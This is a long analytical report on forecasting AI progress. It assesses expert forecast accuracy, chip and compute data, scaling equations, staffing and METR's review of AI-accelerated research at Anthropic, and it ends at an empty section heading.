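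Two mistakes in Todd's own forecasts probably explain much of the general underestimate. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points. If scores grow by a steady multiple, that rise is a doubling, and the same pace would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. Scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%, but at the low scores where the panel started, counting gains in points makes forecasts much too low.

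The choice of cases matters a lot to Todd's ranking. Most are questions that Todd had personally forecast, either in a March 2025 article or for the panel. Todd added conspicuous examples such as mathematics and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In that scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. People who follow AI closely tend to write about what is changing quickly, so a list like this includes few cases where a forecast could have been too optimistic. The exceptions include Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high, and AI's effects on GDP and employment, which most forecasters correctly expected not to be large yet.

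A different choice of cases gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then.

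The two lists conflict partly because the ledger counts a forecast as wrong once its date passes, while Todd allows a delay of a year. A company leader whose date is a year too early is wrong under the ledger's rule, but may be much closer than a researcher whose date is 28 years too late. Forecasts that attract attention also tend to be bold, which probably makes company leaders look worse in the ledger than they would in a full record of what they said. Neither list is a random sample, so I would not use either to decide how much weight each group deserves.

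### From one year ahead to twenty

Most of the scored forecasts looked only a year or two ahead. Within that range, the time horizon seems to matter little for accuracy. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts about two years out scored no worse than those less than a year out, according to Open Philanthropy. The 2016 survey looked further ahead. The surveyed researchers' total held up for ten years, but their dates for mathematics were wrong by decades.

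Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over one year also do so over twenty, and found none either way. Even one good year is a weak guide to the next. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, explains that by March she had concluded that the software forecasts she published in January 2026 were much too low.

The 2025 survey allowed a more direct check because respondents also predicted when HLMI would arrive. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

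People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree about how much a benchmark score reveals about progress towards general ability. Checking more one-year benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement, because both could predict every score correctly.

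## How well do chip purchases and factory capacity predict AI capability?

Companies have to order chips, factory time, buildings and electricity months or years before they can use them to train an AI system, so these purchases are an early indication of how much compute developers will have. Forecasting AI capability from that compute has become harder since 2024.

### From a spending plan to a released model

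Planned spending goes through several stages before it leads to a new AI model. Companies set budgets and order chips. Factories, mostly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the chips on silicon wafers and package them with memory. Builders install the chips in data centres with enough electricity, and developers train models on them and release those models to the public some months later.

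Companies publish figures on the early stages, but from delivery onward outsiders rely mostly on three Epoch AI collections: *AI Chip Sales*, *AI data centers* and *Trends in AI*.

| Stage | Who publishes a figure, and how often | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans | Large cloud companies, every quarter | Statements of intent, which companies can revise |
| Chip orders | Buyers and sellers, when they announce a deal | Incomplete, and often spread over several years |
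| Wafers and packaging | TSMC reports revenue monthly; analysts estimate packaging capacity | Revenue is exact but mixes AI chips with others; capacity estimates are rough |
| Delivered chips | Epoch AI, by quarter | Usually within about 1.5 times either way |
| Data centres with power | Epoch AI, as sites change | Covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute |
| Training runs | Epoch AI, as models appear | Poor where developers keep their compute secret |
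| Released models | Developers, on release | Exact |

Spending guidance comes first and is partly soft data. Microsoft, Amazon and the other large cloud companies report what they spent in their accounts, but their guidance for the year ahead is closer to a survey answer. It is a good kind of survey answer because the companies are describing their own plans and control how much they spend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of their capital spending at about 70% a year, and the companies guided for similar growth in 2026.

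The AI developers' own plans are less regular and more ambitious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Some plans also involve less new capacity than they appear to. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had already built, which gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's total.

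Chip delivery is the first stage at which outsiders can estimate compute directly. Epoch AI starts from the data centre revenue that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports each quarter. It splits this revenue between chip models, relying mostly on Nvidia's earnings commentary, and divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. Its estimates are best for Nvidia and worst for Amazon's own chips, about which Amazon says little. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed.

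Rated speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot when running a model for users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6 times. Rated compute can therefore miss much of the growth in useful capacity.

Chip sales also include chips that are not yet running. Companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Nobody outside the companies knows the true delay. The cloud company CoreWeave put its own delay at about three months in May 2025 and at weeks by the end of that year.

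Data centres give the earliest warning, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

A forecaster also needs to know who uses the chips, because global chip sales understate growth in compute at the leading developers. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025.

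The figures are even less reliable for training runs, because developers rarely publish the compute used to train closed models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, so using that estimate to show that compute explains benchmark scores would be circular.

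Release adds a further delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

### Effective compute, with current numbers

Forecasters can use compute to predict ability because of **scaling laws**, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2020. They found that pretraining loss, a model's error when it predicts unseen text, falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

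Better methods also lower the loss. **Effective compute** combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, a training run of the same size has three times the effective compute. Such gains are loosely called "algorithmic", though they include the effect of better training data.

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the cost of a leading training run grows 3.5 times a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. For efficiency, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval of two to fifty. Multiplying fivefold compute growth by these efficiency estimates suggests that effective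 compute grows about 50 times a year, though anything from 10 to 250 times is plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 10 times, which it calls conservative.

The next step is from effective compute to ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and fit this equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one recipe. The average estimate of k was 0.168.

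Fivefold growth in compute then adds 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 units a year, and the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated add 0.30. Judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, one of these units equals roughly 23 points on the published index. So compute contributes about 6 points a year and efficiency about 7, for a total of 13, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measures. This match doesn't test the equation, because Ho and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain as whatever compute did not explain.

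Because ability rises with the logarithm of compute, errors in counting chips have little effect on forecasts. A count that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 changes the forecast by about 1.6 points, or six weeks of progress at the current pace. Uncertainty about efficiency matters far more, since the difference between twofold and fiftyfold annual gains changes the forecast by 12 points a year, nearly as much as the whole trend.

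Even the split between the two sources of progress is uncertain. Estimates of k from the three Llama families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts compute's share of recent progress between about 35% and 60%.

### How closely scores follow compute

The largest study of the relationship covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They used a regression of the same kind that economists use for consumer spending:

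ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + error

Here y is the model's score. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others. With both terms held fixed, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

The amount of compute used for a model is a weak guide to its score. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Two models from the same company and period could differ greatly in efficiency. The model at the 90th percentile of efficiency scored as high as the one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute.

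Mertens and colleagues found a much stronger relationship among the best models and attributed 80–90% of their performance to compute. Between the first and last periods, the top models' compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5. But this result depends heavily on the top scorers in those two periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The study also excludes reasoning models, which were taking over the top places when its data ended.

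Compute may predict the best performance developers can achieve more reliably than it predicts how well a particular model will perform. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares open models before and after post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. Among models with only pretraining, larger ones often scored lower than smaller ones. After post-training, the best score at each level of compute rose steadily as compute increased. This helps forecasters, who usually want to know what the best system will do.

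Ho and colleagues also found that capability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. They built the scores without using dates or compute, so the method did not create the pattern. A linear fit on the scores explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

But none of these studies tests, as economists would, whether chip data improve a forecast that already uses past scores. In most years they could not have improved it much, because training compute has grown at a nearly constant rate since 2020. While that growth stays constant, a forecast based on compute matches one made by extending a line through past scores. Chip data can help only when growth in chip purchases or factory capacity changes.

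A surge in chip sales may have predicted faster AI progress once. According to Epoch AI, the compute that chipmakers sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In Ho and colleagues' data, the yearly gain in capability nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. If chip sales were a leading indicator, one would expect faster progress within a year or so of a surge. Reasoning models are a more direct explanation, though, and the capability trend has not fallen back since growth in chip sales slowed. Reasoning models may have arrived sooner because laboratories had more compute for experiments, but one episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

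### What a compute slowdown would do

Compute at the leading developers has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, sustaining fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from around $1 trillion.

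Money may run short before chips do. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow, but that depends on lenders' confidence that AI will be profitable.

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on whether finding better methods also takes compute. Suppose training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, instead of fivefold. In the worked example, compute's contribution would fall from about 6 points a year to 3.5. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, total progress would fall from 13 points a year to about 10. But researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which also use compute. Compute doubles 2.3 times a year when it grows fivefold and 1.3 times a year when it grows 2.5-fold.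 If efficiency gains slowed in the same proportion, total progress would fall to about 7 points a year.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon as a function of effective compute. They assume that efficiency improves with the compute that laboratories spend on experiments, though new ideas get harder to find. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Under the model's assumptions, the two growth rates are therefore proportional, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

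To check part of this, they tested the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, whose models differ in size but share methods. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for each model's ratio of training data to size. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, though the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models.

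They then took OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would succeed on 50% of month-long tasks by 2029. With the slowdown, that moves to 2033. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. If the tapering at the top is real, the delays get longer, and the one for 50% success on week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The theory is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Two quantities that both grow exponentially over the same years will look proportional whether or not one drives the other. The comparison within model families tests only the effect of training compute at fixed methods, so it provides no evidence that compute drives better methods. The forecast also takes the slowdown from a company's plan, so it relies partly on soft data. OpenAI's spending plans have changed a lot since then.

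Whitfill and colleagues also leave researchers out of their main model. When they add staff numbers, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Replacing researchers with AI could make a much larger difference, but the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods so fast that progress accelerates without more chips. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected compute limits to slow time horizons only somewhat, partly because laboratories would put more effort into algorithms. They also thought AI would do a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. By March 2026, horizons were already growing faster than implied by Cotra's forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. A forecaster who believes that AI research can now speed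 itself up should give chip purchases less weight than Whitfill and colleagues' model does.

### Why training size now predicts less

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of the largest language models anyone had trained, in February 2025. GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute but scored much higher, 2.65 against 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Much of the post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

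Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so a small model that runs for longer before answering can beat a large one that answers at once. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16 in 2024, slightly above the later and much larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI found that reasoning methods were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

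A very large training run can also produce a disappointing model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

All of this weakens the link between ability and the size of a training run more than the link between ability and total compute, because total compute includes the chips used for reinforcement learning, long answers and experiments. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A company's total compute is probably now a better indicator than the compute of its largest run, and it is easier to estimate because power capacity and spending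 become public more often than training details. However, nobody has a long enough record of total compute at several companies to test whether it is the better indicator.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary so much that forecasters can reach very different conclusions from the same chip data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency improves about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16 to 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The higher estimate is based on the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute, so it also includes gains from better data and post-training. Such models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones.

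Efficiency and compute are also hard to separate. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from that period in small training runs and, even after adding others from the literature, could account for less than a factor of 100. Much of the rest appears only in large runs. In a tiny run, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, and in a run 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. Multiplying compute by a fixed efficiency gain therefore overstates the contribution of new ideas and understates that of chips. A compute slowdown would also reduce efficiency gains, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

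Chip counts measure compute but don't show which skills developers will build with it. The same count could precede a system that proves theorems or one that folds laundry, so it would not have helped the researchers who in 2016 predicted those milestones in the wrong order. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their overall scores and worse on one that requires recognising places from images, while Google's models showed the reverse. These differences reflect what each company chose to train for. Surveys of people who know those choices could provide information about future skills that chip counts lack.

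### How well experts forecast the inputs

Opinion surveys can also ask about compute, but one early set of forecasts was very poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which included a question about spending on the largest AI training runs. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared the answers with the inputs to an Epoch AI model that extrapolates from past data. The table shows the yearly growth forecast by each source, the equivalent growth over four years, and Epoch AI's current estimate of actual growth.

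| Source | Growth a year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 1.3–1.5 times |
| Experts | 5.7–19.5% | 1.2–2 times |
| Epoch AI's model | 34–91% | 3–13 times |
| Measured trend | 250% (3.5 times) | 150 times |

The measured trend is an average that may include some years before the tournament, and the forecasts run to 2030, so they cannot be fully scored yet. But the direction of the error is clear. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

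Epoch AI's range was also too low. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of final training runs roughly tripled every year from 2009 to 2022. Extending that trend would have produced a forecast close to the measured figure and much more accurate than those of either group of forecasters or Epoch AI's own model.

Some forecasters expected slow growth because they thought that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that the recent trend was unsustainable, or that a shortage of data would keep models small. The belief about stable costs was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, but OpenAI had not yet announced the model. The superforecasters estimated spending at the time to be $35 million. Respondents without inside knowledge can have outdated beliefs even about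 the present, and probably few of the forecasters had such knowledge.

These answers greatly changed the projected date of transformative AI, meaning AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year. Epoch AI's model estimates how much compute such AI requires and projects when developers will have it. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, and 2065 with the superforecasters' forecasts. Spending growth made the biggest difference. The superforecasters probably didn't accept the model, since they separately gave a 3.75% chance of such AI by 2070, while the model gave 53% with their inputs.

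Forecasts on a more recent question also look likely to be too low. The institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 92 gigawatts for large data centres by the end of 2030, which implies growth of about 9 gigawatts a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and some outside forecasters expect each to have 5 or 6 by the end of 2026. The two companies' combined capacity would then grow by 7 to 9 gigawatts in one year. Part of that increase will come from existing sites, such as Colossus 1, so the comparison isn't exact.

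The panel's answers were also close to a publicly available projection. The International Energy Agency expected 62 to 108 gigawatts in 2030, with a midpoint of 85. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters said 86 and the public said 83.

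## What do hiring and companies' internal records predict?

Compute is one input to AI progress, and the people who decide how to use it are another. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI research as economists model a factory:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of research, K is computing power, L is the number of people in jobs relevant to AI research, and A covers everything else. In an equation of this form, each exponent should equal the share of income that goes to that input. US research and development organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on staff, so labour's exponent is 0.8.

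The low exponent on computing would explain why papers and patents have doubled only every ten years while computing power has doubled every two. In ten years, computing power (K) doubles five times, which multiplies output by 2^(5 × 0.2) = 2. The model fits papers and patents well but AI test scores less well, because the scores have doubled every two and a half to three years. It also fits much better than a rule in which output grows as fast as computing power, but that is a weak test when all the series rise steadily.

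### Counting researchers

Company headcounts are the most direct measure of staff. Epoch AI collects them from company statements and press reports and tries to count only full-time, permanent employees. The counts are hard to compare because Google's covers its AI division and may leave out the kind of support staff that OpenAI's includes, and because companies differ in how much work they contract out.

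Companies usually post jobs before they hire, but one posting can cover many positions. Published papers list authors and their employers, so they could be used to count researchers separately from other staff, but companies keep much of their research secret.

The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 staff to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. By 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times. If it meets that target, its staff will have grown about 2.2 times a year since 2023. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year over roughly the same period, so compute per employee has nearly doubled each year. Many of the planned hires are in sales and customer support, so they are of little use for forecasting research. Staff counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI notes that the latest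 staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are older than the latest revenue figures.

There appears to be no published test of whether hiring predicts how capable later models are. Such a test would check whether staff numbers from a year or two earlier improve forecasts based on past benchmark scores and compute, but there is probably too little data for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses headcounts, wages and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but it has only 27 yearly observations, and its headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff.

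Whitfill and Wu examined whether researchers can substitute for compute by estimating how far companies shift from one to the other when their relative prices change. If researchers can substitute for compute, a burst of hiring should speed up progress even at a company that gets no more chips. A value above 1 means that the two inputs replace each other easily, and a value near 0 means that companies need them in fixed proportions. One model gave 2.58. A second, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models used the same 27 observations but led to opposite conclusions about hiring.

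The compute figures are also shaky. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, but Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

### When AI does part of the research

Staff numbers measure research labour only while people do all the research. Whitfill and Wu write the total as

L = H + (A × K) ÷ c

where H is the number of human researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for running AI systems, and c is the compute needed to run one AI that can replace a researcher. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and runs AI systems that do the work of 500 more. Doubling its staff raises research labour by 80%. If its AI systems do the work of 18,000 people, doubling the staff raises it by only 10%.

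Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing before 2025 and that an AI could replace a researcher completely. The second assumption may understate how much research depends on people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as many interdependent tasks, with a shrinking share that only humans can do. If that is right, the number of people doing those remaining tasks would still matter a great deal, but a company's total headcount would not reveal that number.

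Spending on AI labour may now be more informative than staff numbers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. That pace would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, so it can't last long. Spending doesn't measure how much of the agents' work was useful.

Forecasters expect the link between staff and results to weaken further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025, the median expert gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would have reported valuations of $10 billion or more by the end of 2032. The share of new hires at the top technology companies with a year's experience or less had fallen from 15% in 2023 to about 7%, and the experts expected it to stay there through 2040. Some panelists attributed this to AI and others to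 the economy.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's own records could settle some of this. The fullest outside look at such records so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training progress, training compute, headcount, and records of how staff used AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists employee surveys. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

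The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

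The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and other assumptions stretch or compress the top of the scale. Under the alternative assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

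Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, and the published evidence can't rule it out.

METR's headline estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, is a judgement based on this ratio and on evidence METR could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is therefore partly expert opinion, although these experts had seen far more data than most people who answer surveys about AI.

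METR's estimate of how much AI contributed is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate, which would make hiring less likely to be the main cause. But Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report, and outsiders can't check the staff figures.

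Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this in November 2026 had been less than 4%.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a record of which methods worked would be useful to a rival, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement.

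There are some grounds for trusting METR's conclusions, because it kept control of them, took no payment from Anthropic, and published its disagreements with the company. But METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

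An earlier case shows how much detail a company's public wording can leave out. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that number, but also with 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

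### Records and self-reports

Companies' internal evidence includes both measurements and staff opinion. Experiment logs, benchmark scores and counts of code are measurements. Employees' estimates of how much faster AI makes them are opinions, even when given as numbers. The share of research tasks that AI has automated is a measurement if it comes from logs of whether AI or staff did the work, but closer to an opinion if staff rate how automated each task is.

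In October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls, using emoji reactions to vote, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It had already criticised a more formal survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, which the company's February 2026 risk report relied on along with internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

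Measured records also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold. In a July note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated what that implied for researchers' productivity. If coding took half of their time before AI, and research output depends equally on code and on everything else, then eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Even that may be too high, because AI often writes longer code for the same function and makes it easy to write code that is barely useful. Others at METR disagreed with the modelling.

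Cotra worked backward from the doubled pace of progress to the productivity it would require. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, research labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times to account for new ideas getting harder to find.

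| Quantity | Figure | How people arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark progress, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times | Test scores |
| Code output | 8 times | Company count |
| Researchers' productivity, inferred from code | 2.3–2.9 times | Kwa's models |
| Research labour needed to double progress | About 10 times | Cotra's model |
| Speed at their own work | About 12 times | Staff polls |

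Cotra finds the match between the last two rows surprisingly good, but it supports the polls less than it seems to, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. With Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.8 for labour, methods that improve two to three times as fast would need only 2.4 to 4 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Equal weights are probably closer to the truth than 0.8, since AI companies spend much more on computing than most research organisations do, but nobody has measured the weights well enough to use the match as a check on the polls.

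### A trial in which feeling and measurement disagreed

The best evidence on whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their work comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 software developers who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. AI use was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

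The developers made this mistake even after doing the work. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown was 2% to 39%, so the size of their error is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts their sense that AI had sped them up. The trial shows that people can confidently report a speedup when AI has slowed them down. It was small, though, and tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code very well, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff in 2026 are slower with AI or are overestimating its benefit by the same factor.

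METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result alone rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates.

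By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any single task had taken.

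The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helped most, and this problem gets worse as the tools improve. A randomised trial needs people who will work without AI, and AI companies may have few of them left. METR has considered paying more, running shorter and more intensive trials, and setting fixed tasks. It also still uses surveys, which METR (2026) calls a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. In its spring 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since a person can finish more tasks without producing much more of value.

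Individual speed is also a poor guide to a company's progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside estimate, put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for overall AI progress. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait for chips to run it, and the experiment may fail.

### What outsiders can forecast

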